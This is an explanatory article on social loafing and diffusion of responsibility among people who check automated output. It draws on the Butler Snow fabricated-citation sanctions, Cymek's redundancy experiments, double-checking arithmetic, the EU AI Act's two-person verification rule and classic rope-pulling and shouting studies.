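# Social loafing and diffusion of responsibility when several people check automated output

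## What it means for several people to check a machine's output

Social loafing is putting less effort into a joint task than into the same task alone. Diffusion of responsibility is a related tendency to feel less obliged to act because others could act, or seem to have acted already. Psychologists have studied loafing in tasks as simple as clapping and pulling a rope. Both ideas are relevant whenever two or more people are asked to check a machine's output. Hospitals and airlines often arrange such checks, assuming that a second person will catch what the first one missed.

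In May 2025, lawyers at the American firm Butler Snow filed two motions in defence of a former head of Alabama's prison system. The motions contained five false citations, all from ChatGPT. Some of the cases did not exist, and others had nothing to do with the point at issue. The US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) describes what each of the three lawyers who worked on the text did. A partner added the citations to a colleague's draft without looking them up. The colleague corrected the grammar and typing but left the legal authorities alone, as he usually did when a supervisor had added them. The head of the practice group did not read the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday evening, mostly its facts and bold headings, and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. The opposing prisoner objected that the citations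 looked invented, and the judge searched for them herself and found nothing. She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

Five invented citations could have got past three lawyers for several reasons. Each lawyer may have checked less carefully than he would have alone, or assumed that another had done the checking. Or all three may have checked properly and still missed the errors, since an invented citation looks much like a real one. These explanations call for different remedies. Naming one responsible person might help if each was relying on the others, but it would do little if all three had checked carefully.

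At Butler Snow the evidence favours the first two. The head of the group told the court that he had not reviewed the second motion in the detail he would have given it as "the sole reviewing attorney", because the partner had already been through it. He also expected whoever added a citation to have verified it. Nobody looked the cases up, so this was not a matter of someone checking them and missing the errors. It is less clear why the partner skipped the search, which he called a serious error in judgment. All of this comes from lawyers explaining themselves to a judge who was about to punish them, and no one can test whether the head of the group would have read more closely that Sunday evening as the only reviewer.

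Most cases are less well documented. In October 2025 West Midlands Police, in England, gave the local safety advisory group (a body that advises on large public events) a written report about a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report mentioned an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham that never took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, gave the Home Secretary his preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. One interviewee had told his inspectors that the reference to the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool. The force's most senior level had apparently approved the report, although some of its material had never passed through the force's own intelligence structure. The chief constable at first denied that the force had used AI and later admitted it, according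 to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. These accounts don't show whether the people who approved the report skimmed it, relied on one another, or read it closely and found nothing suspicious about the match.

### Checks, misses and false alarms

To check automated output, a person compares it with a source other than the machine that produced it. Automation researchers call this a cross-check. A lawyer can check a legal citation by finding the decision in a law database, and a control-room operator can check a displayed message by opening the sensor readings behind it. The drafter at Butler Snow read the partner's additions and could have caught a misspelt name, but he could not have caught an invented case because he did not compare the citation with any source. Signatures are even weaker evidence of a check than reading. The two motions carried five lawyers' names, and two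 of those lawyers had taken no part in writing or reviewing either motion.

A miss is an error in the machine's output that a checker lets through. A false alarm is a correct item that the checker flags as an error. Researchers need to count both, because a checker who flagged every line of a report would miss nothing but would not separate the errors from the correct lines.

People checking a machine can miss a problem in two ways. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, take the distinction from earlier work by Linda Skitka and others. A person who follows a false output commits an error of commission, as the lawyers did when they filed the citations. A person who fails to respond to a problem because the machine gave no sign of it commits an error of omission, as when a pilot overlooks a slow loss of altitude because no warning has sounded. Errors of omission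 are probably harder to guard against, since nothing on the screen prompts the person to look.

Automation complacency makes both forms more likely. It means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, usually after the machine has worked well for a long time. In the account that Cymek and colleagues adopt, people learn it as a long run of correct outputs gradually leads them to shift their attention elsewhere, and the risk is greatest with highly reliable systems. Someone who checks a very reliable machine only now and then may be dividing limited time sensibly, and whether that counts as complacency depends on how often the machine fails and how serious a failure would be.

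Complacency needs only one person and one machine, whereas social loafing needs a group. The term "algorithmic loafing" can blur this distinction. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use it in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* for following a machine's recommendations without thinking them through, by analogy with loafing among people. The analogy is fair, but if colleagues are taken away, someone who relies on the machine will keep doing so, while someone who relied on those colleagues should start checking more.

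### Three ways to share a check

Redundant checking means that two or more people check the same items for the same errors. If one person verifies the figures in a report and another verifies the names, the checking is not redundant, because only one person is looking for each error. At Butler Snow, the head of the group treated the partner's pass through the motion as a review, but it did not count as a review of the citations, because the partner had added them.

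Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, sorts redundant checking by when people check and what they know of each other's findings. In parallel checking, people work at the same time. For example, two pilots both watch the autopilot, and either can take over if it fails. In blind sequential checking, the second person checks after the first without seeing the first person's findings. For example, one nurse works out a patient's dose from the chart, and a second nurse then works it out without seeing the first answer. Open sequential checking, which Cymek calls nonblinded, differs only in that the second nurse can see the first nurse's answer from the start.

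In open checking, the second person sees the first person's answer, and this changes the second person's job. A nurse who calculates a dose afresh has to produce a number. If she already has the first nurse's figure, she can glance at it and agree that it looks about right, and her initials on the chart will be the same as if she had done the sum. Open checking also has an advantage, because the second person can examine the first person's doubtful calls and withdraw the false alarms.

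In office work, people can often see only part of what others have done. According to the drafter, the partner's changes to the first Butler Snow motion arrived as marked revisions and his changes to the second arrived as plain text. Neither form showed which citations anyone had looked up.

### Why shared checks lose effort or errors

The term "social loafing" refers to a person's behavior, whatever the reason for it. A checker loafs if she does less with a partner than she would alone, whether she is bored, unobserved or confident in the partner.

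One possible reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which the checker feels less strongly that the duty is hers. Besides slowing her down, this can lead her to skip the check altogether if she believes a colleague has already made it. If the colleague skips it for the same reason, nobody checks the output.

Free riding is a more calculating reason. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, a review of research on effort in groups, describes people who contribute less because the others seem likely to succeed without them, and who expect to share in the benefit. A free rider may know that the check is his job and still judge that it will make no difference. Shepperd distinguishes this from the sucker effect, in which people hold back to avoid carrying a partner who is slacking. A checker might stop reading because she notices that her colleague initials everything unread,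 and the two would then look alike to an observer.

Poor coordination can make a group miss errors even when everyone works as hard as they would alone. Two people who pull a rope at slightly different moments exert less force together than the sum of their separate pulls. Shepperd leaves such losses out of his review because they do not arise from low motivation. In checking, two analysts might each spend a full afternoon on a forty-page report, both starting at page one and running out of time at page twenty-five. Dividing the report between them would get the last fifteen pages read, whereas appealing to their sense of duty would not.

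### How experimenters tell them apart

Experimenters compare solo checkers, who alone are responsible for a check, with people whom they give the same task but lead to believe that a partner shares it. Both groups work with the same machine for the same length of time, so complacency and fatigue should affect both. A difference between the groups then suggests that sharing the task caused it. The Butler Snow case has no such comparison.

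Cymek and colleagues ran their experiment in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated system that reported the state of one reaction chamber after another, with messages such as "temperature high", and proposed an action. Some participants did everything alone. The others met a crewmate, who sat at the next workstation behind a partition, and learned that both of them would monitor the automation and that only the team's performance would count. To verify a message, a participant had to click open two readings. The computer logged every click, and the researchers counted a full cross-check only when the same person had opened both.

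The automation made no mistakes in the main session of about 48 minutes, though participants had heard that it was not perfect. The experiment could therefore measure only effort. This is useful because a person who skips every cross-check will miss no errors while the machine is working correctly, but counting their clicks reveals the habit before it does any damage.

Cymek measured effort and outcome in a task modelled on breast-cancer screening. Participants searched blurred images for the letter E among similar-looking Fs, using the mouse to move a small window that sharpened the area beneath it. Cymek recorded both how much of each image they uncovered and how long they took, because people can save effort either by sweeping the whole image too fast to notice anything or by studying only part of it carefully. The outcome measures were the Es that participants found and the false alarms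 they raised, on an F or on a patch of noise.

The partners in these image searches were real people in the same room. They logged in together and saw an icon flash as if their computers were exchanging files, but the computers were never connected. In the open version of the task, the second checker saw marks that Cymek had scripted in advance, so that every second checker had the same earlier findings and one careless or gifted colleague could not distort the comparison. The partners were also strangers, and a session lasted only about an hour. The head of the group at Butler Snow, by contrast, had worked with the partner involved for more than a decade and said he had never before known him to add a citation without validating it. An hour with a stranger does not build that kind of trust, so loafing may be greater among long-time colleagues than in the laboratory.

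Measuring effort separately from outcome helps distinguish the possible explanations for a missed error. If people who share a check open fewer readings than solo checkers, or look for less time, they are loafing, even if they miss no errors that day. If they look just as long as solo checkers and miss just as many errors, effort is not the problem, and the errors are probably hard to see. A count of missed errors alone could not distinguish these situations.

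Records of clicks and time spent reveal little about motives, because a checker who feels less responsible and one who is free riding can leave identical logs. Experimenters therefore ask participants directly. Cymek and colleagues had them rate how far they felt solely responsible for each task, and Cymek asked participants whether they had occasionally relied on their partner to get a short rest. The answers depend on people being honest and understanding their own reasons, so the evidence on why people loaf is weaker than the evidence on whether they do.

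The same records also yield a pair score, which counts the errors or items caught by at least one of two checkers. Researchers can measure effort the same way, by counting the items that at least one of them verified. The pair score can go up while each member's effort goes down. For example, a solo checker might verify eight of the ten figures in a report, while two people who share the job loaf and verify only six each. If they skip the same four figures, the pair covers less than the solo checker would have. If they skip different ones, they cover all ten. If each picks six at random, they cover between eight and nine on average, slightly more than the solo checker, but they do twelve verifications instead of eight. A pair that counts every flag from either member also accumulates both members' false alarms.

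How much a second checker helps depends on how hard both people work and how often they miss the same errors. Colleagues in the same office are likely to miss similar errors, because they learn the same habits about what needs checking and whose work to trust. At Butler Snow, all three lawyers left the same five citations unverified.

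## The view that more checkers catch more errors

A second checker should catch many of the errors the first one misses, provided that both work as hard as they would alone and tend to miss different errors. Engineers first made this argument about machines. Suppose a component fails one time in ten. If two are installed so that either can do the job, and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in a hundred. A third component reduces this to one in a thousand. Engineers call this redundancy and have long used it to build dependable systems out of less dependable parts. Safety analysts then recommended the same principle for people. According to Cymek and colleagues, the advice to have more people monitor automation applies especially to nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft.

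Cymek lists several arguments for double checking besides the arithmetic. Two people bring different skills, and together they spend more time on the task. If one is biased or unreliable, the other can make up for it, as when a second radiologist notices a cyst that the first overlooked.

The case for more checkers looks strongest where errors are rare. Breast screening finds about three to five cancers in every thousand cases, and people miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it probably also affects people who check a machine that is nearly always right. Besides adding checkers, employers can train them better, give them detection software, or insert fake threats into the X-ray images that baggage screeners see, so that threats turn up more often. Unlike these remedies, adding a second checker doesn't require anyone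 to know why the first one missed the error.

Many industries act on this reasoning. Aircraft and large ships with advanced automation carry at least two people who can watch the autopilot. In breast screening, two radiologists read the same X-rays. The programmer Eric Raymond similarly claimed that bugs in open-source software become easy to find once enough people are looking.

Airport security is a less clear case. One screener looks at the X-ray of each bag and sends anything suspicious to a colleague for a closer look. If the colleague sees only the flagged bags, she can clear an innocent one, but she can't find a knife in a bag that the first screener let through. A second person can catch what the first missed only by checking the items that the first person cleared.

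### The arithmetic of a second checker

Let p be the chance that one person, working alone, catches a given error. The chance that this person misses it is 1 − p. If the second person is equally good, and is no more likely to miss the errors that the first one missed than any others, the chance that both miss is (1 − p) × (1 − p). With n people it is (1 − p)^n. The group catches the error whenever at least one member does, so its catch rate is

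1 − (1 − p)^n

Cymek gives the example of a person who catches 70% of errors. Two such people would catch 91% between them, and three would catch 97.3%. Each additional person helps less than the one before because fewer errors are left to find, so a fourth would raise the total only to 99.2%.

### The cost in false alarms

The formula counts an error as caught if either person flags it, and the same rule applies to mistaken flags. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of correct items, both leave a correct item unflagged 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. The pair therefore raises false alarms on 9.75% of correct items, nearly double the rate for one person. Three people would raise them on about 14%.

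False alarms add up quickly when errors are rare. Suppose four of a thousand screening cases are cancers, and use the same illustrative rates, with each reader catching 70% of cancers and wrongly flagging 5% of healthy patients. One reader finds 2.8 of the cancers on average and raises about 50 false alarms, while two readers find 3.6 and raise about 97. The second reader therefore finds less than one additional cancer and sends about 47 more healthy patients for a further look. That may still be worthwhile, since a missed cancer can kill and a further look is often harmless, but it depends on what happens to those 47 people.

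An organisation can avoid the extra false alarms by acting only when both checkers flag an item. With the same rates, the pair would then raise false alarms on 0.25% of correct items, but it would catch only 49% of errors, fewer than one person would catch alone. A compromise is to have a third person settle disagreements, though that person will sometimes reject a correct flag.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

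Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, part of the article on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, requires a two-person check for systems that identify people remotely. The organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it (European Commission, *Article 14*, online consolidated text as of 27 July 2026).

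The rule is narrower than it may sound. Article 3 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The European Commission gives the example of software that compares a picture from a security camera with an indexed collection of pictures from the internet. A camera at a stadium gate that checks each arriving fan against a list of banned people falls outside the definition, because the fans actively step in front of it. According to the extract in Statewatch's *Annex I*, the Act also excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so the rule would not cover a gate that compares a traveller's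 face with her passport photograph.

A further exception applies in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum when the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This could remove the second verifier from some of the cases where a wrong match does the most damage, such as an arrest.

Nobody has to follow the rule yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the Commission's copy shows no change to the wording of Article 14. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the high-risk requirements to this class of system only from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market or in service by then must meet them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

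Here the formula applies to false matches, in which the system has named the wrong person. Either verifier can stop the organisation from acting by declining to confirm. If each verifier alone would catch 70% of false matches, two would let through 9% of them instead of 30%. Verifiers will also reject some correct matches, and if each alone would reject 5%, two would reject 9.75%. Recital 73 of the Act's preamble, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, justifies the second person by the consequences of an incorrect match for the person concerned. On that reasoning, losing some correct matches is the lesser harm.

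Two verifiers cannot catch the system's failures to recognise someone, because they look only at the matches it reports. Article 14 also does not specify whether the second verifier may see the first one's verdict. The word "separately" suggests two checks, but a verifier who knows that a colleague has confirmed the match could do the second very quickly. The recital allows both verifiers to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine, but it has no equivalent provision about relying on each other.

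### How much effort a pair can lose

Suppose that sharing the job makes both people check less well, so that each keeps only a share k of the catch rate they would have alone. A person who catches 70% alone and keeps half of that catches 35%. Each checker's catch rate is now kp, and the pair catches 1 − (1 − kp)² of the errors. The pair does no better than one diligent person when

1 − (1 − kp)² = p

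Moving the terms around gives (1 − kp)² = 1 − p. Taking the square root of both sides gives 1 − kp = √(1 − p), and therefore

k = (1 − √(1 − p)) / p

The pair catches more errors than a solo checker only if each person keeps more than this share. Below that, the organisation would catch more errors with one person who knew the job was theirs alone.

| One person alone catches | Two catch at full effort | Loss each can afford before the pair only equals one person | Two catch if each loses 20% |
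|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 44% | 54% |
| 70% | 91% | 35% | 81% |
| 95% | 99.75% | 18% | 94% |

The first two rows support double checking. When errors are hard to find, two people can loaf a good deal and still catch more than one person working alone. Cymek similarly predicted that pairs would outperform solo inspectors in the image searches even if both people loafed, because loafing tends to be moderate and the gain from pairing people of middling reliability is usually large.

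In the last row, one careful person would catch nearly all the errors, and a 20% loss is enough to make the pair worse than that person. The second checker can help only with errors the first one missed. If the first catches 95 errors in a hundred, that leaves five, while loafing reduces what each person catches across all hundred. As p approaches 100%, the largest loss at which the pair still matches one careful person shrinks towards zero.

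Much of the work of checking automated output is easy if someone actually does it. Anyone who looks up an invented legal citation, for example, will find that the case doesn't exist. Cymek and colleagues say that one motivated and diligent person can, in most cases, cross-check automation completely reliably. So loafing may do the most harm in the tasks where adding a second person seems the most obvious precaution. Supporters of a second checker can fairly reply that few people stay motivated and diligent through a long shift beside a machine that rarely fails. If boredom has already cut the share of errors a solo checker catches from 95% to 70%, a pair can lose more effort before it does worse than one person.

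Both people also have to loaf for the pair to do worse than one person working alone, because a partner who keeps working at full strength catches as many errors as before. With p at 0.7, the pair still catches 80.5% of errors when one partner's catch rate falls to half its solo level. A second pilot is useful if the first one faints, even with a good deal of loafing on ordinary flights.

The share k measures errors caught, not minutes worked. In the simulated chemical plant the two nearly match, because a participant either opens both readings or doesn't. In a search through blurred images, the easiest targets may turn up early, so a person who stops halfway through the allotted time could still find well over half of the targets. A pair searching such images could therefore cut its hours by more than the table suggests before falling behind.

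A pair that catches only as many errors as one person still does more work. If catch rate falls in proportion to effort, two people who each put in 35% less effort do about 1.3 times the work of a solo checker for the same result. If the solo checker catches 95% of errors, a pair that matches that rate does about 1.6 times the work.

### What the argument assumes

The 91% figure assumes that the checkers are independent and that each works as hard as they would alone. Either condition can fail without the other. Two people working at full effort can still miss the same errors, perhaps because the errors are hard for anyone to see, and then the second person adds less than the formula predicts. The table covers the other case, in which the checkers miss different errors but both loaf. If both conditions fail, a pair can tolerate less loss of effort than the table shows.

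Machines meet these conditions more easily than people do. A pump runs the same way whether or not there is a spare beside it. People usually know that someone else is doing the same task, and Cymek and colleagues argue that this knowledge by itself violates the requirement of independence. Cymek therefore treats the 91% and 97.3% as theoretical values and considers the real gain from a second person difficult to judge. Scott Sagan made a stronger claim in 2004, arguing that adding guards to a facility can make it less secure.

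Knowing about a partner could also make people work harder. Cymek cites research in which another person's presence raised effort on simple, well-practised tasks, and research in which group members tried to outdo one another when observers could tell their contributions apart. Some people also work harder because they expect a partner to perform badly, which is called social compensation. In the formula, k would then be greater than 1. If two checkers who each catch 70% of errors alone both caught a tenth more when paired, together they would catch about 95% of the errors instead of 91%.

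An organisation that has always used two checkers may be unable to tell which of these applies to its own staff. It can count the errors the pair catches, but it has no record of what either person would have caught alone, so it has no value of p to put into the formula.

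## The view that people check less when the work is shared

People who distrust shared checking can cite experiments that compare shared work with solo work, a comparison that an organisation with two permanent checkers lacks. Since the nineteenth century, these experiments have mostly found that people do less when they work with others. On this view, adding a second checker means paying another salary and also getting less effort from the first checker, who eases off once there is a colleague to share the work. This can happen to capable people who mean to do the job properly.

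### Ringelmann's rope

The research began with Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer. He studied how horses and oxen worked in groups before he turned to people, according to Schimmel and Daniel's textbook chapter *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*. He had people pull on a rope, alone and together, and measured the force. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) reproduce his figures in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*. One person pulled 63 kg on average, three people together pulled 160 kg and eight pulled 248 kg. Each of the eight therefore contributed about 31 kg, half of what a person pulled alone.

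For decades psychologists knew this study only from a German summary published in 1927, and Latané and colleagues thought Ringelmann was a German psychologist who had never published it. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, later described the original article and corrected his nationality and profession.

Ringelmann himself blamed poor coordination. The psychologist Ivan Steiner showed in 1972 that this fits the figures well. If every pair of people who have to coordinate counts as one link, two people have one link, three have three and eight have 28. Compared with the sum of the solo pulls, the pair lost about 9 kg, the trio 29 kg and the group of eight 256 kg, which is between 9 and 10 kg per link. Poor timing could explain the whole loss even if everyone pulled as hard as they could.

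If poor coordination explained the whole loss, Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiment would not apply to checking, because two people who read the same report at separate desks don't have to act at the same moment. The experiment is relevant only if some of the loss came from people trying less hard, and Ringelmann's measurements of real groups can't show whether it did.

### Partners who were not there

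Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, first repeated the rope pulling with groups of up to six. They then blindfolded each participant, who thought that between one and five others were pulling on the same rope. The others were assistants who only pretended to pull, so any drop in force had to come from the participant and not from poor timing between pullers.

People pulled with less force even when their partners were imaginary. With one imaginary partner they pulled at 90% of their solo strength, and with two or more at about 85%. *The Ringelmann effect* reports significant losses with the first and second believed co-worker and little further change as more were added.

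George Levinger, who had helped to run the study, pointed out a flaw in its design. When participants were not pulling, they watched the assistants pull, so they would have realised that idle people were watching them too, and that the audience was largest when they pulled alone. Perhaps people made a special effort when everyone was watching them, and did not slacken in groups.

Latané and colleagues therefore chose making noise, a task in which the audience stayed the same size. In their first experiment, groups of six male students sat in a semicircle and cheered or clapped as loudly as they could for five seconds, alone, in pairs, in fours or all together. In pairs, each person's share of the sound pressure was 71% of what he produced alone. It fell to 51% in groups of four and 40% in groups of six.

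Acoustics predicts almost exactly these losses even when nobody loafs. Voices that are not in step with one another add up in power, and sound pressure grows only with the square root of power. Six people shouting at full strength therefore produce about two and a half times the pressure of one, or 41% of the solo figure per person. The prediction is 71% for a pair and 50% for four people. The first experiment on its own is therefore no evidence that anyone tried less hard. Latané and colleagues listed interference between sound waves among the possible causes and ran a second experiment to separate lost effort from the rest.

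This time 36 male students, tested six at a time, wore blindfolds and headphones that played a loud recording of six people shouting, so they could not hear themselves or one another. Before each trial a voice on the tape announced who was to shout. On some trials the experimenters switched one student's headphones to a different track, which told him that he would shout with one other person or that all six would shout. The others heard that only he would shout. He therefore shouted alone while believing that others were shouting with him. The audience was the same on every trial.

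| Output per person, as a share of output alone | Real pair | Real group of six | Believed pair | Believed group of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope pulling, Ingham and colleagues | 91% | 78% | 90% | 85% |
| Shouting, Latané and colleagues | 66% | 36% | 82% | 74% |

The last two columns matter most for checking because they show what one person did when only his belief about the others changed, so neither timing nor acoustics can explain the results. Latané and colleagues also concluded that reduced effort caused about half the loss in the real shouting groups. That estimate is less certain because it depends on an assumption about how the voices of people shouting at full strength combine.

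In both experiments, the first partner reduced effort more than any later one. The shouters' effort fell by 18 percentage points when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and by only another eight when they believed five were. If checkers behave the same way, most of the drop in effort comes from adding a second checker, and a third or fourth would lower each person's effort only a little more.

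Suppose that sharing a check reduced people's catch rate by the same proportion as believing they had one partner reduced the shouters' output. By the formula for pairs, two people who each catch 70% of errors alone would then catch 82% together, clearly better than one. Two people who each catch 95% alone would still catch 95% together, so the second person would add nothing. With the rope pullers' smaller loss, the same pairs would catch 86% and 98%. But shouting for a few seconds is very different from checking invoices for an afternoon, and the loss in checking could be larger or smaller.

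### Why a partner lowers effort

Latané and colleagues offered several explanations. People may have expected others not to pull their weight, and held back to avoid doing more than their share. Or they may have aimed to make only enough noise, which is easier with help, rather than as much as possible. The researchers doubted this second explanation because they had made the students say "As loud as we can!" together before the first trial. A checker gets no such reminder and may well do only as much checking as seems enough.

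Another explanation is that nobody in a group can tell who shouted how loudly, so both slacking and extra effort go unnoticed. If n people share the group's reward equally, each gets only 1/n of what his own extra effort earns. Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Latané later gave each shouter his own microphone and told him they could identify his output on every trial, and the difference between shouting alone and shouting in company disappeared.

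The same people shouted both alone and in groups, so they may have saved their strength in the groups for the trials that counted towards their own scores. An employee who has her own work as well as a shared check could do the same. She would seem to be loafing on the check while working as hard as ever over the whole day, and a manager who urged her to try harder might only move her effort from her own work to the check.

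In an air-pump experiment described by Shepperd, Norbert Kerr tested how a partner's behaviour affects effort. Some participants worked alone towards a fixed target. Those with a capable, hard-working partner pumped less than the solo participants, apparently because the partner was doing enough. Those with a capable partner who slacked also pumped less. But participants who worked beside a capable slacker without sharing a result pumped as hard as the solo ones, so those who slowed down with a slacking partner weren't just copying the partner. They seem to have been unwilling to do the partner's share of the work.

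### The average across 78 studies

In a 1993 meta-analysis, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled the results of 78 studies and found that people did worse on shared tasks than on solo ones, by 0.44 standard deviations on average. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person on a shared task does better than only about a third of people working alone.

How much an average loafing effect of 0.44 standard deviations would reduce checking depends on how much solo checkers differ from one another. If they catch 95% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the effect would lower each person's rate to about 90.6%. Two such people would together catch over 99% of errors if their misses were independent, so they would still do better than one person checking alone. The effect would have to be nearly four times as large for the pair to do worse.

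The average is a poor guide to the effect in any one workplace, because its size varied a great deal with the circumstances. Karau and Williams found that it depended especially on culture, how meaningful the task was, how well people expected their co-workers to perform, and whether anyone could evaluate the individual's contribution. An employer can change all of these except culture.

The evidence on culture is hard to apply to shared checking. Schimmel and Daniel cite a 1989 comparison by Christopher Earley in which people from China loafed less than people from the United States, and they suggest that collectivist societies press people harder to contribute. But Shepperd describes an experiment by Toshio Yamagishi in which students worked in threes on a word-recognition task and could leave the group to be paid only for their own performance. When leaving cost money, Japanese students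 left more often than American ones. Yamagishi's explanation was that cooperation in Japan depends more on people watching and sanctioning one another, which the experiment made impossible. If he is right, low loafing in a Japanese or Chinese office may depend on colleagues being able to see each other's work, which two checkers who receive the same files on separate screens may be unable to do.

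### Has the effect held up?

Researchers have found loafing on many tasks besides pulling ropes and shouting. Shepperd's review lists swimming in relay races, pumping air, solving mazes, folding paper moons, judging poems and editorials, and watching a screen for signals, which is much closer to checking a machine. Ingham and colleagues replicated Ringelmann's result some decades later, and Latané and colleagues then tested a different task in which participants still believed they had partners. Since the effect appears across such varied tasks, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one apparatus.

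The size of the effect is less certain. Most of these studies were done before psychologists began to preregister their experiments, which means stating publicly in advance what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Without preregistration, a researcher can try several analyses and report the one that works, and journals can publish successes and leave failures unpublished. Either practice would inflate an average such as 0.44. The studies were also small. The second shouting experiment had six groups, and the statistical tests treated each group as a single case.

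The distortion is probably limited, because many experimenters were trying to make loafing disappear by adding a microphone or a reward, or by making the task more interesting. They hoped to find that people worked as hard together as alone, and such results had a good chance of publication, although only alongside a condition in which people loafed.

Schimmel and Daniel present social loafing as an established effect that varies with circumstances. They cite later work, including studies of workplace groups, but no preregistered replication of the classic experiments and no meta-analysis newer than Karau and Williams's. The evidence that the effect exists is strong, but with no such checks cited, 0.44 is better read as a likely upper value for the average than as a precise estimate.

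### The Collective Effort Model

Karau and Williams explained the pattern with their Collective Effort Model. It builds on expectancy theory, an account of motivation that Victor Vroom made popular among industrial psychologists in the 1960s. According to expectancy theory, people work hard when they expect the effort to improve their performance, expect the performance to bring about some outcome, and value that outcome. If any of these conditions is missing, the others cannot make up for it.

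When a person works alone, her performance leads directly to the outcome. Sharing the task adds steps. Her performance has to change the group's performance, the group's performance has to bring the group some result, and enough of that result has to reach her. Her effort can seem pointless at any of these steps.

Suppose an accounts clerk checks invoices that software has read and entered into a payment system. The software is nearly always right. A colleague checks the same invoices.

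The first link is between her effort and her own performance. If she opens the scanned invoice and compares the amounts, she will almost certainly spot a wrong figure, whether or not a colleague is also checking. Someone checking for a subtler error, such as a forged invoice that looks genuine, might expect to miss it however long she looked. She would then put in little effort whether or not anyone shared the work, so an experimenter comparing solo and shared checkers would find no loafing, even though both were making little effort.

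The colleague matters at the second link. Suppose the software misreads one invoice in 500 and the clerk handles 100 a day, so she gets a misread one about every five working days. If she were the only checker, skipping every check would let through about one wrong payment a week. With a colleague who catches nine errors in ten, it would let through about one every ten weeks, so her checks would prevent a tenth as much harm. If the colleague catches only half, her checks would prevent about one wrong payment every two weeks. She is unlikely to know the real rate, so how hard she works will depend on how many errors she believes her colleague catches.

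An extra person pulling a rope adds some force however hard the others pull, but a second person who catches the same wrong invoice adds nothing. Kerr and Steven Bruun studied this difference in a 1983 air-blowing experiment that gave some pairs the score of their better member and others the score of their weaker one. Participants who thought they were the stronger partner worked harder when the better score counted, and those who thought they were the weaker partner worked harder when the weaker score counted. Redundant checking resembles scoring by the better member, since one person's catch is enough for both. A trainee checking beside an expert would therefore ease off, although the employer may have put the trainee there to learn.

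The third link is the value of the outcome. A wrong payment costs the firm money, but the clerk may not feel the loss, and any blame is shared because two names are on the file. She may still care about the result. In a study by Michele Brickner and others, students wrote down their thoughts about a proposed compulsory final exam, alone or in pairs. Those in pairs wrote down more thoughts when the exam would apply to them than when it was for another college or for students years later. People who enjoy mental effort also kept working as hard on a thinking task when their results were pooled, but not on a physical one.

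People may also try harder when they like their colleagues. At a secretarial school, students who expected the experimenter to combine their typing speeds with those of three randomly chosen classmates typed more slowly than students working alone. Students grouped with friends they had chosen tended to type faster than those working alone. Familiar colleagues could therefore check better than strangers because they want to do well for one another, or worse because each is confident that the other has done the job. In the Butler Snow case, a decade of working together seems to have had the second effect.

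### What the model predicts for checkers

The clerk's example suggests that the gap between solo and shared checking should be widest when the software is fairly reliable but not almost perfect. Suppose she opens a scan only when it has at least one chance in 1,000 of preventing a wrong payment. If the software is wrong on one invoice in 500, she will check when she is alone. With a colleague who catches nine errors in ten, her chance of making a difference falls to one in 5,000, and she will stop. If the software is wrong on one invoice in ten, she will check with or without the colleague, and if it is wrong on one in 10,000, she won't check in either case. Real people don't apply such a sharp cut-off, but the same pattern should hold. Researchers who tested only software that participants believed to be almost perfect might find no loafing, because the solo checkers had also stopped looking.

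The view also predicts that loafing depends on how difficult the check is. Harkins and Richard Petty asked people to list uses for an object, either under their own names or anonymously as part of a group of nine. People in the anonymous group held back when the object was a knife, but not when it was a detached doorknob, which has few obvious uses. This is plausibly because people expect others to cover the obvious uses of a knife, but not the uses they think of for a doorknob. By the same logic, checkers should loaf most on errors that anyone would spot, which are also the errors where a pair's loafing does the most harm.

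A bad partner can lead people to do less work or more. In Kerr's experiment, people did less when a capable partner slacked. In three experiments by Williams and Karau, people worked harder to make up for a partner they expected to do badly. They did so when they generally distrusted others, when the partner said he would not try hard on a task described as reflecting intelligence, and when they thought the partner incapable. In the third experiment, the extra effort appeared only among people who cared how the pair did.

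The model explains this with the value link. A weak partner makes a person's own effort more necessary, but that is a reason to work only if the person cares about the result. A clerk who cares about wrong payments should check more carefully when her colleague initials everything unread, while one who doesn't care will probably start doing the same. So an employer who learns that one checker is careless can't tell how carefully the other is checking without knowing how much she minds the errors.

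### Shepperd's remedies

Shepperd, whose review was published in the same year as the meta-analysis, also starts from expectancy theory and describes most of the mechanism in the same way, though the two papers are sometimes treated as rivals. He differs mainly in sorting the evidence by what would restore effort, with a remedy matched to each reason people have for withholding it.

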